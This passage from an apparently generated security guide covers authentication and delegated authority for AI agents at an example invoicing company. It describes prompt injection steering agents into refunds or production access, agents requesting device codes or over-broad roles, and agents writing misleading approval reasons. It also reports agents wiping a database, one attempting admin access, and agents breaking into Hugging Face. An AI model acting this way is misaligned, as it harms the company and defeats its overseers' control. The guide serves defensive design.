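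Websites have to add support too. A bound session can turn into an ordinary one without anyone noticing. Chrome uses ordinary cookies if the computer has no secure place for the key, according to Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*. Helme's company, Report URI, found two faults that removed the protection while everything appeared to work, as he recounts in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*. An operator can check that sessions are still bound by copying a cookie from a test account to another computer and waiting to see whether it stops working.

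Single sign-on leaves a further gap, because the identity provider may bind its session to the laptop while the cloud console issues its own unbound cookie. Ackerman and colleagues say they are still extending DBSC to tie both sessions to the same key. They also report a significant fall in session theft where Google has used DBSC, but give no figures.

Malicious software on the laptop can still use a session without stealing it. W3C acknowledges that any program running as the user will probably be able to request signatures from the session key. DBSC prevents the attacker from moving the session to another computer, so they have to work from the administrator's laptop. The company has a better chance of detecting them there and can end their access by cleaning or disconnecting the machine.

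### Authorising someone else's session

Televisions and meeting-room screens often have no convenient keyboard, so many identity providers offer device-code sign-in. The screen displays a short code, which the user enters on the provider's website from a phone or laptop. After the user signs in there, the provider opens a session on the screen.

In device-code phishing, an attacker starts this process on their own computer and sends the code to a victim with a plausible reason to enter it. The victim enters it on the provider's real website, where a passkey works normally because the address is correct, and the provider opens the session for the attacker. Microsoft says that a user who has already signed in may only have to enter the code and confirm. Codes last 15 minutes, but attackers can get around this limit by requesting a code only when the victim follows a link to the phishing page.

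The best defence is to turn device-code sign-in off. Microsoft's *Block authentication flows with Conditional Access policy* advises getting as close as possible to a complete block. *Conditional Access* is the part of Microsoft's identity provider that applies an organisation's rules to sign-ins. An administrator selects all users and applications, excludes the emergency accounts, and runs the policy in report-only mode to see who would be affected before enforcing it. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a log of edits to Microsoft's manuals, includes a description of device-code sign-in as rarely used by customers but frequently used by attackers.

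An organisation that needs device-code sign-in for meeting-room screens can allow it only for those devices in a particular network location. Microsoft's system also records that a session began with a device code. If the policy allows such sessions in one application but not another, the system can block the user from the second, even if they use a different sign-in method there.

If someone falls for the trick, changing their password is not enough. Microsoft warns that access tokens may keep working for up to an hour after an administrator revokes the user's sessions, and recommends temporarily disabling the account. In some cases, attackers registered their own device within ten minutes to keep their access, so the administrator should also check for new devices.

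### Recovery as a second sign-in system

People lose security keys, so a company needs some way to let them back in. Whatever it accepts in place of the key becomes another way to sign in. If a caller can get a new key registered by giving a staff number and a date of birth, those two facts are all that protect the account.

In April 2025, attackers got into the British retailer Marks & Spencer by impersonating someone. The company suspended online orders for more than six weeks and expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that July that the attackers had the details of the person they impersonated, and that a third party was involved. Press reports said a help desk had reset an employee's password. Norman did not describe the deception step by step, but asking for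 personal details is a weak check against someone who already has them.

Most lost keys should not involve a help desk at all. The administrator can sign in with their spare, remove the lost key and register a replacement. For the rare case in which both are gone, the invoicing company could use this procedure:

1. The person who receives the request ends the call and rings the administrator on the number in the staff records.
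2. A colleague who knows the administrator checks their identity in person. A video call is a weaker substitute, since an attacker may be able to fake a face and voice.
3. A second employee approves the reset.
4. The company notifies the administrator through every contact method on record, and tells the other staff.
5. After 24 hours without an objection, the engineer registers two new keys, removes the old ones and ends all existing sessions.

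The waiting period gives the real administrator time to object, and the notices make it likely that they will. A notice sent only by email could fail, because Microsoft found intruders creating inbox rules that hid or redirected messages. The delay would be a serious problem if the administrator lost both keys during an outage, so the company needs separate emergency access, not a faster reset.

The same care has to extend to suppliers. If the domain registrar's help desk will reset the company's account for anyone who can receive texts sent to the administrator's number, an attacker may call the registrar and the phone company instead. The company should ask each supplier how it handles lost credentials and whether it can require a stricter procedure.

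The support agent should have no part in resets because it reads messages from strangers, and an obvious prompt injection attack would be to ask it to replace the administrator's key.

### Agents inside an administrator's account

Many people run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts. NIST calls this convenient but warns that the agent can then impersonate the user and act with all of their access. Such agents are also hard to track in a central inventory. If an agent running under an administrator's account changes a production setting, the log shows the administrator's name, and it is hard to tell whether the administrator knew about the change.

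Remote access controls give little protection against an agent running on an administrator's managed laptop, because the agent is already behind the gateway and the administrator has already signed in. The agent may be able to use an open console session, an SSH certificate with six hours left or a live VPN connection. Device-bound sessions prevent a thief from using a stolen session on another machine, but the agent is on the administrator's own machine. Hidden instructions in a web page could therefore cause the agent to access production systems when the administrator had only asked it to summarise the page.

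An agent can also obtain access by asking for it. NIST notes that an agent's requests for more information could be used to collect passwords. An agent that cannot sign in to a service might also display a device code and ask the administrator to enter it. If the administrator does, the agent gets its own session with the administrator's permissions, as a phisher would. Blocking device-code sign-in prevents this too.

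NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. On an administrator's laptop, the sandbox has to block access to the browser's stored data, key files, and the background program that signs SSH connections on request. It also needs its own network rules, or the agent could use the laptop's VPN. The administrator can test the sandbox by running a harmless command from inside it against each production system. Every system should refuse the command.

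Keeping agents off that laptop altogether is safer. The administrator could use one computer for privileged work and another for email, browsing and agents. An SSH key stored on a security key can require a touch for each new connection, which stops an agent from connecting unnoticed. The agent could still type commands into a connection the administrator had already opened.

### The example service's remote-access rules

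The invoicing company can adopt most of these rules with products it already has. It should start with the outside test and the block on device codes, because both are quick and neither requires a new feature from a supplier.

| Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Try every remote entrance each month from an outside computer with only a password | A forgotten portal lacks a second factor, as at Change Healthcare |
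| Require a security key at the gateway, cloud console and registrar, including for local logins | A stolen password works at a side entrance |
| Issue eight-hour SSH certificates and delete old keys from the servers | A former contractor or a thief uses an old key |
| Make the servers refuse any connection that does not come through the gateway | An intruder avoids the gateway's checks and recording |
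| End privileged sessions after 12 hours, or 15 minutes of inactivity, and bind them to the device where possible | A thief uses a copied cookie on another computer |
| Use DPoP for the company's own access tokens | Someone finds a token in a log |
| Block device-code sign-in for all staff | A user authorises an attacker's session |
| Require an identity check in person, two employees and a 24-hour wait to replace all of an administrator's keys | An impostor persuades someone to reset the account |
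| Allow privileged work only from a managed laptop with no agents on it | Malicious software or an agent uses an open session |

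## Credentials and delegated authority for AI agents

An agent that runs on a server can't use an administrator's logged-in session, so people often give it their own password or a permanent key. It is safer to give the agent its own identity and, for each task, a short-lived token that grants only part of a person's authority.

### Why an agent should not hold a person's credentials

Suppose the invoicing company's support worker shares their password with the support agent. The agent can then impersonate the worker, as an agent in an administrator's account can impersonate the administrator. To stop the agent, someone has to change the worker's password. NIST calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts, and singles out payments and health records, where an organisation may have to prove who did what.

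Giving the agent the secret behind the worker's one-time codes makes this worse. An authenticator app calculates each code from that secret and the time:

code = shorten(HMAC(secret, number of 30-second periods since 1970))

HMAC is a function whose output nobody can predict without the secret. Anyone who has the secret can generate every future code. If the agent's configuration file contains both the password and the secret, a thief who copies the file gets both factors.

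Software could sign with a copied passkey at any hour, so the "user present" flag would no longer show that a person had touched anything. The browser's domain check would still prevent the passkey from being used on fake sites, but a manipulated agent could do damage on the real site. An agent may also leak any secret that appears in the text its model reads, since an attacker can use prompt injection to make the model repeat it.

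A fixed API key at least keeps the worker's own login private. NIST says such keys are often the fastest way to get a trial agent working, but they give broad access with no finer limits. They also outlast the work, since a key may stay valid for years when a sub-agent needs it for only four minutes.

If a service accepts only a password, the company can create a separate account for the agent, with a narrow role, and keep the password in another program that signs in for it. Agents that operate websites through a browser are harder to control. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, that they bypass the authorisation checks companies have built into their APIs, the interfaces meant for programs.

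### How running software gets an identity

A program that uses a secret to obtain its credentials has to store that secret, which could be stolen. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for workload identity, avoids this by checking the running program itself. SPIRE, software that implements the standard, has a central server that signs identities and a helper on every machine, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*. The helper is called an agent, but it contains no language model.

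The invoicing company's support agent would get its identity like this:

1. The engineer registers an identity, such as invoices.example/support-agent, and the conditions a program must meet to receive it. These could include the machine it runs on, its user account there and the location of its program file.
2. The helper obtains a signed document from the cloud provider that identifies the machine, and sends it to the SPIRE server.
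3. The server checks the document with the cloud provider. It then gives the helper an identity of its own and the list of programs it may vouch for.
4. The helper gets certificates for those programs from the server and keeps them ready.
5. The support agent's program starts and asks the helper for its identity, without sending a password or key.
6. The helper asks the operating system which program is calling, under which user account and from which file.
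7. If the answers match the registered conditions, the helper gives the program its certificate and private key.
8. Before the certificate expires, the helper replaces it.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* describes a setting that lets the operator choose how long identities last. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but it makes the agents depend more on the server. If certificates last an hour and the helper renews them halfway through, some agents could lose access once the server has been down for 30 minutes.

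SPIRE can issue a program's identity as a certificate or a token. SPIFFE advises using certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can reuse it to pose as the program. Tokens are sometimes the only choice, for example when another program relays traffic between two services.

A company with only a few agents may not want to run SPIRE. The large cloud providers have their own systems for giving identities to programs running on their machines, and these can be enough if everything runs in one cloud.

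### What a workload identity proves

The support agent's certificate shows that an approved machine was running a program that met the registered conditions when the helper checked it, but not that anyone wants the model's next action. Otsuka and colleagues likewise describe workload identity as proof that a trusted process is connected, with no guarantee of what it will do. If the agent reads a customer's false refund instruction, its certificate remains valid because the program, machine and user account have not changed.

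The proof is also only as reliable as the conditions the engineer registers. If the support agent and the deployment agent run on the same machine under the same user account, and the engineer registers only the machine and the account, either agent can get the other's identity. The company should therefore run each agent under its own account, and preferably on its own machine. The SPIRE server needs the same protection as the authority that signs SSH certificates, because anyone who controls the server can create any identity.

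### Exchanging a user's token for an agent's

Workload identity establishes which program is calling, but not whom it is working for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard way to combine the two. It distinguishes between impersonation, where the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the user, and delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both parties.

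Suppose a customer has paid an invoice twice, and the support worker asks the support agent to refund one payment:

1. The company's support software gives the agent a token that identifies the worker. Only the identity provider accepts this token.
2. The agent sends it to the identity provider as the "subject token", with its own workload identity as the "actor token". It asks for permission to create refunds at the payment gateway, which holds the payment processor's API key.
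3. The identity provider checks both tokens. The subject token can include a "may_act" field that lists who may act for the worker, and the provider confirms that the support agent is there.
4. The provider issues a new token for the agent to use at the gateway.

If the agent requests a token exchange without an actor token, the exchange can produce only an impersonation token. The company should therefore set its identity provider to refuse such requests from agents.

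The new token might contain these fields, with the time written in readable form:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | login.invoices.example | The identity provider that signed the token |
| sub | support-worker-3 | The user whose authority the agent is using |
| act | invoices.example/support-agent | The agent that is acting |
| aud | payments.invoices.example | The service that should accept the token |
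| scope | refunds:create | The permitted kind of operation |
| exp | 14:05 | The expiry time, five minutes after issue |

When the agent requests the refund, the gateway makes these checks:

1. It verifies the signature with the identity provider's public key. If anyone has changed a field, the signature no longer matches.
2. It confirms that it trusts the issuer and that the intended service is itself. A token for the customer records would fail here.
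3. It checks that the token has not expired.
4. It checks that the scope covers creating a refund.
5. It checks that the worker may issue refunds and that the support agent may do so for a worker.
6. If the token is tied to a key, it also requires proof that the agent holds that key.

If every check succeeds, the gateway sends the refund to the payment processor and records both names. The agent never sees the processor's key.

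These checks help against the false note on an invoice only if the agent cannot get a refund token whenever it asks. An agent answering an unrelated question should have no such token, so a person or another system has to decide whether the task calls for a refund. In this example, the worker could mark the complaint as a billing dispute, and the identity provider could require that mark before issuing the token. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system that chooses scopes by comparing their meaning with the task, but they note that such choices may depend on a language model, which an attacker might also mislead.

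The agent should also request a separate token for each service. Jones and colleagues explain that a token request covers every combination of the scopes and services in it:

requested access = scopes × services

An agent that requests "read" and "create" access to both customer records and the payment gateway is requesting four permissions, including permission to create customer records, which it may not need.

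### Narrowing permissions for a second agent

Suppose the support agent asks another agent, which specialises in payment histories, to check whether the customer really paid twice. The history agent needs to read invoices but not refund them. If the support agent simply passed on the worker's token, the history agent could exchange it for refund permission. The permissions should shrink at each step:

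permissions(history agent) ⊆ permissions(support agent) ⊆ permissions(worker)

A support agent gets a token for calling a history agent, and the token only permits reading invoices. The history agent exchanges that token for one it can use to access the customer records.

| Token | Acting agent | Earlier agent | Accepted by | Scope | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the refund | Support agent | None | Payment gateway | refunds:create | 14:05 |
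| For calling the history agent | Support agent | None | History agent | invoices:read | 14:05 |
| For reading invoices | History agent | Support agent | Customer records | invoices:read | 14:03 |

All three tokens identify the same worker. The token exchange standard permits this narrowing but does not require it, so the company has to set the identity provider to refuse any exchange that would add a scope or extend the expiry time.

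Some systems build the restriction into the token. Zhou and Zhang mention one based on macaroons, a kind of token to which any holder can add a restriction. Each restriction changes the signature:

new signature = HMAC(old signature, added restriction)

The service that issued the macaroon knows the original key, so it can repeat the signature calculation. An agent that receives only the narrowed macaroon cannot remove the last restriction, because that requires the previous signature, which the agent cannot derive from the new one. This guarantees that an agent can only narrow the authority it passes on, without a call to the identity provider, but the service has to understand every restriction.

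The token exchange standard handles long chains of agents poorly. A token can list earlier agents, but Jones and colleagues forbid the receiving service to use that list in access decisions, which may consider only the user, the current agent and the token's other main fields. If the company suspects that an attacker controls the support agent, the customer records service cannot use that agent's presence in the list as a reason to refuse the history agent's token, so the identity provider has to refuse the exchange beforehand. Cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel tokens already made from it, which is another reason for short expiry times.

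The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) observes that existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token. For now, a company that accepts another company's agents has to agree with that company on how to represent delegation.

### Why a scope cannot express a refund limit

The scope "refunds:create" allows refunds of any amount on any invoice. The company could define a scope called "refunds:up-to-50", but it would need others for different amounts, customers and invoices. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets a token carry more specific permissions. The token for the worker's task could then permit one refund of up to $40 on invoice 8841. The identity provider should take the amount from the payment record, because a figure supplied by the agent could come from a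 customer's false note.

A limit on each refund does not limit the total. An agent with a reusable token for refunds of up to $40 could issue ten in five minutes and send out $400. The gateway can prevent this by accepting each token only once or by capping the running total.

The gateway can exceed a daily limit if it checks simultaneous requests against the same running total. If the limit is $100 and the agent has already refunded $40, two simultaneous requests for $50 would each appear to bring the total to $90. The gateway would accept both, and the total would reach $140. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that tracks an agent's history and budget, and note that its guarantee depends on decisions being made one at a time. The gateway should therefore reserve the first $50 before it considers the second request.

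### Token, broker or policy service

Operators can combine these parts in three main ways. The agent can hold a token, a broker can hold the credential and make the call for the agent, or a policy service can check every action before it happens.

| Design | What it prevents | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds a token | Use at another service, outside the scope or after expiry | Narrow scopes, and services that check every field |
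| Broker holds the credential | Theft of the credential from the agent | A well-protected broker that limits what it will send |
| Policy service checks each action | Actions that break a rule on amount, recipient or history | Complete coverage, accurate facts and constant availability |

Letting the agent hold a token is the simplest design and suits services that already support OAuth. Its main weakness is that the agent's software or files can leak the token. The agent can also misuse the token within its scope.

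A broker is useful for services that accept only a fixed API key, as the invoicing company's payment processor does. But a broker that forwards every request becomes a confused deputy itself, because it uses its credential for whatever the agent requests. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, SUDP, that ties a user's approval to a precise description of one operation. The broker checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. If the worker approves a $40 refund on invoice 8841, the agent cannot use that approval for another invoice.

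A policy service can apply the most detailed rules. The gateway might query it to check whether the support agent, acting for this worker, may refund $40 on this invoice to the card used to pay it. AuthZEN, a specification that NIST mentions, standardizes such queries. Some research systems also check where a value came from. ToolFence, for example, restricts the sources of sensitive details, so an operator could require the destination of a refund to come from the original payment, not from a customer's message.

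Every route to the protected system has to pass through the check, or an agent with a stray token could bypass it, as PocketOS's agent would have. The target can also change between the check and the action, for instance if an approved file name comes to refer to a different file. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that first identifies the actual object and then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

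If the policy service fails, the gateway must either refuse all requests or allow them all. Refusing makes sense for refunds, since a customer can wait an hour for money. The company could let the support agent hold a token for reading ordinary help pages, and use both the broker and the policy service for payments and other actions that the company cannot undo.

### The Drift token theft

A broker that keeps credentials for many customers is an attractive target. Drift, an AI chat agent for sales enquiries that belonged to the software company Salesloft, kept its customers' OAuth tokens in its own cloud environment. The tokens were for the other systems that customers had connected to Drift, including Salesforce, where many companies store customer and sales records.

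Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that intruders had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June 2025. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. According to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), Salesloft had stored deployment secrets in GitHub, so the security of its cloud environment depended on that account.

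*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the intruders used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August. They queried customer accounts, support cases, users and sales opportunities. On 9 August they also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

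CyberScoop quotes Larsen as saying that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). Neither figure is a reliable total, because the first includes organisations that may not have been affected and the second leaves out any affected companies that had not come forward.

In Google Workspace, the limits on the tokens confined the intruders to accounts connected to Drift. In Salesforce, however, the intruders searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys. Permission to read support cases could therefore lead to much wider access if a customer had pasted a password into a case.

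Strong sign-in would not have stopped the theft, because the tokens worked without it. Very short-lived access tokens would not have been enough either if the intruders also held refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens. Tying the tokens to a private key would have helped only if the key was kept where the intruders could not use it. Accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers would have blocked the requests that came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Google's list of addresses the intruders used includes several Tor addresses.

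The intruders took the tokens from storage, and the accounts of the theft do not describe anyone manipulating Drift's language model. SpecterOps says most customers probably saw Drift as only an approved Salesforce application, although by connecting it they had made their data depend on the security of Salesloft's cloud. A company should therefore ask any agent supplier where it stores customers' tokens, and record each connection in its own inventory.

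Agents may also use credentials that nobody meant them to have. After the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an operator should treat every credential an agent can reach as part of the agent's authority.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a client on the agent's side connects to a server that offers the tools. South notes that the original design had no authentication and that MCP's developers added it after feedback. The current rules, dated 28 July 2026, are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

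Authorisation is still optional, so a server can follow the protocol and accept requests from anyone. A company should therefore test each server by sending it a request without a token. Servers that run on the agent's own computer and communicate with it directly are supposed to take their credentials from the local environment instead of following the protocol's authorisation rules.

For web-based servers that do use authorisation, the main requirements are:

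- The client has to name the intended server when it requests a token.
- The server has to check that the token is for its own use, and reject tokens meant for other services.
- The server may not pass the client's token on to another service.
- The client has to send the token with every request, and never as part of the web address, where it could end up in a log.

Suppose the support agent also uses an outside company's calendar server and mistakenly sends it the payment gateway's token. The calendar server must reject the token, but a malicious server could keep it. The client must therefore also send each server only tokens issued by that server's own authorisation system.

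The ban on passing tokens means an MCP server needs separate credentials for any service behind it. This makes the server a broker, and one that serves many customers could expose all of them, as Drift did. South reported in October 2025 that developers often used their own methods for the connection between the server and those services because MCP had not fully standardised it.

MCP also lets an agent start with few permissions and ask for more. If the agent tries something its token does not allow, the server should reply with the scopes it needs. The client then requests a new token:

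new request = scopes already requested ∪ scopes needed now

The symbol ∪ means that the request includes every permission from both sets. The Agentic AI Foundation says this supports long tasks that need more privileges as they proceed. The agent keeps the permissions it still needs, but it can also accumulate ones it no longer needs. A support agent that needs to issue one refund in the morning could still be requesting refund permission in the afternoon. The company can avoid this by using a new token for each task.

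The initial set of scopes can also be too broad. If the server does not specify the scopes for a request, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list. Under MCP, that list is meant to contain only the scopes that basic functions require, but a careless developer could include every scope.

The Model Context Protocol sends bearer tokens, and requests made with a stolen token would look legitimate, according to its security notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol's scopes are no more precise than ordinary OAuth scopes, so the invoicing company would still have to enforce its refund limit at the gateway.

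### Authority that changes during a task

An OAuth token's contents do not change after the identity provider issues it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that this suits agents badly, because they discover new actions as they work and pass tasks to one another. Their system records delegations as relationships between users, agents and resources, and evaluates them at each request. In outline:

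allowed = existing rules permit it ∧ every delegation is valid now ∧ the resource is in scope

The symbol ∧ means that all three conditions must hold. A delegation might expire after ten seconds or apply only inside the company's network, and a scope might let an agent edit proposals but not budgets. An organisation can add these rules without rewriting its existing permissions.

Ibrahim and Li prove that the added rules preserve the organisation's existing ones and that agents get access only through valid delegations. They also measure the extra processing time on large artificial sets of permissions. These results support the design's soundness but cannot show whether people will delegate the right permissions to their agents.

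An agent's authority can also change after a check but before the action takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order waits in a queue. The system approves the order under version 41 of the agent's authority. The market then becomes more volatile than it was in any of the agent's tests, so the system lowers the agent's trading limit and updates its authority to version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, a gateway rejects it because it carries the old version number.

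Shajari used scenarios with a simulated stockbroker to test whether the system refused actions without explicit permission, reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes, and stopped out-of-date orders. Shajari presents the tests as evidence that the program works in this setting, and does not claim that it would prevent harmful behaviour in general. An old order could still get through if the authority can change between the gateway's last check and the trade itself.

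The invoicing company could use the same idea for queued refunds. Immediately before sending the money, the gateway should check whether the worker has withdrawn the request.

### Whether agents need a new authorisation model

Writing for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo argue that existing identity standards are the right foundation for AI agents. Workload identities and short-lived, tightly scoped tokens with a named recipient are already available, and many current failures come from people not using them. They accept that the standards will have to develop further. South largely agrees for agents that work within one organisation while a user waits, but says OAuth may fall short when agents cross organisations, work unattended for long periods or serve several people at once.

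Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines and rated only workload identity as ready for use with agents. They rated OAuth as a partial solution because it handles one delegation well but not a chain of them. They think the gaps are structural and that engineering alone will not close them, and they want a new design from first principles.

Shajari adds that professional duties and the fear of losing their jobs help to restrain employees with broad permissions, but not agents. This is a good argument for tighter limits on agents, but a policy service can enforce those limits on top of OAuth instead of replacing it. Ibrahim and Li's system likewise builds on an organisation's existing permissions.

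The case for existing standards is stronger for the invoicing company, which controls the identity provider, the agents and the gateway, and so can decide how to narrow tokens and limit refunds. The critics have a better case when several companies are involved. A supplier that receives a request from the third agent in a chain may have no agreed way to verify what the first two agents were allowed to do.

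How to set permissions for a shared agent is unresolved even within one company. If an engineer and a contractor both use an agent in a group chat, letting it combine their permissions could give the contractor the engineer's access to a production database. Limiting it to permissions they both have is safer, but the agent could then do little for the engineer. South says no popular protocol supports shared agents.

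A new model would not necessarily solve the hardest problem either, which is checking whether an agent's actions match what people intended. Otsuka and colleagues list this among the gaps that no current technology fills. An operator can confirm that the support agent has permission to send a $40 refund, but until a reliable method exists, a person may need to judge whether the customer should get it.

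## Temporary privileges and human approval

A token that expires after five minutes limits how long an agent can use a person's authority, but the person's own authority usually doesn't expire. If the invoicing company's engineer can change customers' invoices at any time, so can anyone who takes over the engineer's account. Permission that remains available whether or not anyone is using it is called standing access. Temporary elevation replaces it with extra permission that the engineer requests for a stated purpose and loses after a short time. NIST calls this just-in-time access and notes that it is not yet used everywhere.

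### One temporary elevation

Suppose a faulty release has put the wrong tax rate on 40 invoices, and the engineer has to correct them in the production database. The engineer's everyday role can read the database but not change it.

1. The engineer requests the "invoice repair" role for 30 minutes and gives a reason, including the number of the fault report.
2. The access system checks that the engineer is eligible for the role and that 30 minutes is within its limit. It would reject the same request from the contractor.
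3. The engineer signs in again with their security key, so a thief who has only copied a session can't continue.
4. The system sends the request to the administrator, showing who wants which role, on which database, for how long and why. It refuses an approval from whoever made the request.
5. The administrator approves with their own security key, and the system grants the role until 14:30.
6. The engineer corrects the invoices through the access gateway, which records each command.
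7. At 14:30 the system removes the role and closes any database connection still using it.

The last step, removing the role, can fail without anyone noticing. If removal depends on a scheduled job and the job crashes, the engineer keeps the role. It is safer to put the expiry time in the grant itself and have the database check it. Where a database can't do this, the administrator should get an alert whenever a role outlasts its grant.

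An engineer who needs more time makes a new request, and the administrator decides again. The engineer decides on the administrator's requests. If a fault occurs when only one of them can be reached, that person uses emergency access, which has its own rules. The access system can grant any role, so changing its settings also requires both people.

### Three hours instead of 720

A 30-day month has 720 hours. If the engineer needs the role six times a month, for 30 minutes each time, the comparison is:

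standing access = 30 × 24 = 720 hours

temporary elevation = 6 × 0.5 = 3 hours

reduction = 1 − 3 ÷ 720 ≈ 99.6%

A thief who tried a stolen session at a random moment would have a 1 in 240 chance of finding the role active. This helps against someone who buys old credentials and tries them once.

The risk would fall by 99.6% only if attacks came at random times. Malicious software on the engineer's laptop can wait for the next elevation. An attacker can also trigger one, for example by damaging a few invoices through an application flaw and leaving the engineer to respond. The engineer then makes an honest request, the administrator has a good reason to approve it, and the attacker uses the role once it is active.

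A temporary role has to be narrow as well as brief, because an agent can make mistakes while it has the role. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database took nine seconds, well within a 30-minute limit. Someone with a temporary role may also create an account that outlasts it. The "invoice repair" role should therefore be able to correct invoices but not delete the database or create accounts.

### Requests from agents

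Suppose the incident agent concludes at 3 a.m. that the production database is corrupt and that it should restore a backup. It may ask for permission, but the process differs from the engineer's.

| Step | Engineer | Incident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Any role the engineer is eligible for | One of a few operations listed for this agent |
| Proof of identity | Security key | Workload identity |
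| Approval | The administrator | The engineer or administrator, on their own device |
| More time | A new request | A new request, with a limit on repeats |
| End of access | At the time limit | When the operation finishes, or at the time limit if sooner |
| Approval rules | May propose a change | No access |

The fixed list of requests matters because an agent may ask for far more access than it needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which someone asked Claude Code, its coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it. An agent that can choose only "restore last night's backup" or "add two servers" cannot make such a request.

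The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. They also say that an agent should delegate to another without approval only if the delegation has an expiry timer and a record of who granted what. Putting the ban in the agent's instructions would not be enough, because if the list of eligible roles is a file in the code repository, an agent that can edit and release code can add itself to the list. The engineer should use the agent's credentials to try to approve a request, extend a grant and edit the rules, and all three attempts should fail.

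An agent acting for someone should not let that person bypass the approver. If the support worker tells the support agent to make a large refund, the worker is the real requester and someone else has to approve it. For the same reason, a sub-agent should not approve its parent's request.

The six agencies would allow several agents to jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and would also require a person's approval when the stakes are high. Two agents that use the same model and read the same log may both be misled by the same false instruction in it, so the second agent's approval adds little protection unless it is based on different information.

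An agent can also mislead a human approver, because it usually writes the reason for its own request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company dealt with a similar problem in the automated check, where a second model, called a classifier, decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. A human approver should likewise get the important facts from the systems concerned. For a request to restore a backup, those would include the backup's date and the number of invoices created since then, which the restore would erase. The agent's explanation can appear below these facts, labelled as the agent's.

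### What an approval has to specify

Many agent programs show a question such as "Allow the support agent to use payments?" with a button marked "Allow". The worker who presses it may mean to approve one refund, but the program may treat the answer as permission for any payment until the session ends. A useful approval specifies five details.

| Detail | What could happen if the approval leaves it open |
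|---|---|
| Operation | Permission to correct an invoice also covers deleting it |
| Target | The agent refunds a different invoice |
| Amount | A $30 refund becomes $300 |
| Requester | Another agent uses the approval |
| Expiry | A queued refund goes out after the customer has withdrawn the complaint |

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, describe how SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, enforces such limits with cryptography. It involves a requester, an approver and a custodian, which is the broker that holds the credential. At the invoicing company, these could be the support agent, the support worker and the payment gateway. For a $300 refund on invoice 9120, the protocol would work like this:

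1. The agent makes its usual refund request, with a reference in place of the payment processor's API key. The reference does not work as a key.
2. The custodian receives a description of the operation in a fixed format. It includes the type of action, the credential to use, the details of the refund, the expiry time and the number of permitted uses.
3. The custodian sends the description to the worker's phone with a random number that it will accept only once.
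4. The phone displays the refund. The worker approves it with a passkey, which signs a challenge calculated from the description.
5. The custodian repeats the calculation and checks the signature, the random number and the expiry time. It then makes the refund and gives the agent only the result.

In an ordinary passkey sign-in, the challenge is just a random number. Here it also depends on the operation:

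challenge = hash(label ‖ random number ‖ hash(operation))

The label marks the signature as an SUDP approval. If an attacker changes $300 to $3,000 after the worker approves the refund, the challenge changes and the signature no longer matches. Sending the same approval twice also fails, because the custodian has already used up the random number. The format has no separate field for the requesting agent, so the company would have to include the agent's identity in the refund details.

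The same touch of the passkey also produces a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the API key, so a thief who copied the custodian's stored files would not get a working credential. An "Allow" button normally doesn't protect against this, because the program already has the credential and clicking the button only lets it proceed.

Yu and colleagues compare a single-use approval to the confirmation a bank requires for a transfer. For low-risk work such as reading an inbox, the approver can sign a standing grant, which permits repeated use until it expires. One signature can also cover an ordered list of operations.

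The researchers prove that an agent cannot make the custodian carry out an operation outside the approval if the description includes every detail that affects what happens, the phone displays all of it faithfully, and the agent cannot add anything afterwards. If the description left out the destination card, for example, the worker could approve the right amount and the money could still go to a thief. The proof also assumes that nobody has taken over the custodian while it is running, when the decrypted credential is in its memory.

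Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SUDP will carry out a dangerous operation if the approver sees an accurate description and still approves it. A customer's false note could still lead to a refund if the worker believed it. In their tests, the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to a request, excluding the time a person takes to read and decide. They leave open how much of a burden approvals would be in realistic use, and that burden is the one most likely to determine whether approvals are meaningful.

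### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Attackers exploit this by repeatedly sending sign-in prompts to a victim's phone until the victim taps "Yes". NIST warns that agents that ask for approval too often also train people to approve by reflex, and that such approvals no longer provide accountability.

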